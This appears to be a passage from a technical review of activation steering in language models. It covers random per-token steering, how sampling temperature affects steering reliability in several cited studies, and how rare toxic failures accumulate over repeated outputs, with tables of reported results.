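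The rescaling before the output matrix divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall size, so the same vector has less effect on a large state than on a small one. The bias therefore varies somewhat with the text, even in this simplest case.

Adding v in an earlier layer makes the bias much harder to predict, because each later layer computes its output from the changed state. The final state then contains v plus the changes v caused in later layers, which depend on the text. Later tokens can also draw on the altered states of earlier ones through attention, which combines information from different positions. Multiplying v by W would miss these effects.

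This dependence on context can be useful, since the later layers may fit the added signal into a coherent sentence, but it can also make steering unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from all seven types of prompt they tried worked on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

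### Steering at randomly chosen steps

In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested whether a program needs to steer every token. For each task, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find the ten features that best distinguished toxic, fearful or sad text from a comparison set. They then combined those features into one vector. At each token, the program added the vector to a middle layer with probability p. A second version decided at random, once per text, whether to steer the first 32 or 64 tokens.

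They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2 2B on reducing toxicity after toxic prompts and on adding fear or sadness after neutral ones. Classifiers scored the results. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. The emotion tasks needed more frequent steering, with a p of 0.7 to keep over 75 percent of the full effect. The Gemma results for token-by-token steering show the same difference. They give the average change in the classifier's probability, on a scale from 0 to 1:

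| Chance of steering a token, p | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

At a p of 0.5, the toxicity reduction was 90 percent of its value at 0.9, but the fear effect was only 43 percent of its value at 0.9. This may be because a text can avoid an insult with a few changes of direction but needs repeated additions to sound frightened. On Gemma's toxicity task, perplexity and repetition rose as the program steered more tokens, so steering fewer preserved fluency.

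The experiment used random steering, but it provides little evidence about random sampling because Eshraghi and colleagues generated the text at a temperature of 0.1. That temperature multiplies all differences between logits by ten. A token whose logit is one point below the top token's then has odds of about 1 to 22,000 against the top token, compared with 1 to 2.7 at a temperature of 1. The researchers also chose the vector's strength under these nearly greedy conditions, with a penalty on repeated tokens and limits on how far steering could move the activations. They state that higher temperatures, top-p sampling and beam search remain unexplored.

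Less frequent steering might also help under ordinary sampling, because the bias would act on the tail at fewer steps. But Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as p falls, which could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, steering at every step multiplies the tail's weight by 3.8. Steering half as often at twice the strength would multiply it by about 27 at the steered steps, or about 14 on average over all steps. Strong steering at a few steps can therefore be riskier than weak steering at many, because the tail's weight grows exponentially with strength but only in proportion to frequency.

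### Tests at more than one temperature

Many experiments on hidden-state steering avoid sampling because it makes results harder to interpret. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) used greedy decoding so that random variation would not hide the effect of steering. *Fusion Steering* (2025) also used greedy decoding and left sampling to future work. Greedy decoding is a reasonable way to isolate a steering vector's effect, but it can't show whether the vector also makes bad tokens more likely to be sampled.

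The most favourable evidence comes from *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), which uses a measure of the model's confidence to guide steering. After testing the method under greedy decoding, the paper tests it under sampling, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering commonsense questions at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, using five random seeds for each. Steering improved accuracy at every temperature, and the gain remained stable even as overall accuracy changed.

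A medical experiment had a less reassuring result. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning errors with vectors that pointed from the average state of wrong answers to that of right ones. The changes in accuracy were:

| Decoding | Questions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | +2.0 |
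| T = 0.1 | 1,273 | −0.2 |
| T = 0.3 | 100 | −2.7 |
| T = 0.7 | 100 | −1.3 |
| T = 0.8 | 300 | −6.7 |

At a temperature of 0.8, steering corrected 29 wrong answers and made 49 correct ones wrong. The greater randomness of sampling may have amplified the harm, as Liu suggests, but the choice of questions or variation between runs could explain part of the difference. In a separate 300-question test of the same general approach, the score also fell by 8.0 points, and Liu doesn't attribute that loss to a higher temperature. The tests with 100 questions are too small to show a trend.

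Temperature also affected the vectors. Liu calculated one set from answers generated at 0.8 and another from answers generated at 0.1, then compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layers that best separated right from wrong answers, the average similarity was only 0.41. The 0.1 set had fewer answers, but reducing the 0.8 set to the same size barely changed its vectors, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. A vector built from sampled answers may therefore fit poorly when used under nearly greedy decoding.

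Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found that switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling had no consistent effect on how often steering succeeded or how often the text broke down into repetition or fragments. They steered the tense and aspect of verbs, for example from "She drove" to "She will drive". Under greedy decoding, up to 96 percent of freely generated sentences had the intended tense without breaking down. They tried sampling, at a temperature of 0.7, partly to see whether it would prevent breakdowns, but they give no figures for it.

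None of these results directly tests whether steering makes sampling draw more tokens from the tail. A multiple-choice score doesn't change if an odd word appears in the reasoning but the final answer is still correct, and there are few chances to draw an odd word in a single sentence. A better test would use longer texts and the kind of token record suggested earlier for the n-gram bias.

### Failures over repeated outputs

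Safety filters often have to work every time a model answers, so rare failures matter more than they do for style. If a steered model produces a toxic reply to a prompt 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent. The chance grows quickly with the number of attempts:

| Failure rate per output | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 |
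|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 72% | 99.4% |

A test with one output per prompt can't show how these failures are distributed across prompts. An average rate of 1 percent could mean that every prompt fails 1 percent of the time, in which case about 22 percent of prompts would fail at least once in 25 attempts. It could also mean that 1 percent of prompts always fail and the rest never do, in which case more attempts would reveal no new failing prompts. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated sampling, because a greedy test normally returns the same output each time.

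In the DExperts toxicity test, which drew 25 continuations per prompt, 12.8 percent of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation after steering. If all prompts had been equally risky, only about 0.5 percent of continuations would have been toxic. A test with one continuation per prompt could therefore have made the steered model look almost free of toxicity.

Average toxicity scores can hide the same problem. Eshraghi and colleagues report the mean reduction in toxicity, which could improve even if a few outputs became worse. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on adapting toxicity filters to individual users, also relies on an average. Its method works like DExperts, but the expert and anti-expert are the same model given a respectful instruction and a hostile one. Trache measured the distance between the toxicity scores of the model's answers and those of answers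 users had accepted. The strongest steering reduced this distance by 12.65 percent, but the weakest increased it by 8.65 percent. The model generated all its answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so a steering strength that helps there may not help with other decoding settings.

Users can often change these settings. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the temperature or limit its range and test the steering within that range, but it can't do this for a model that people download. Someone who wants toxic text from a downloaded model can remove the steering, so the greater concern there is a user who raises the temperature to get more varied stories and unknowingly weakens the steering.
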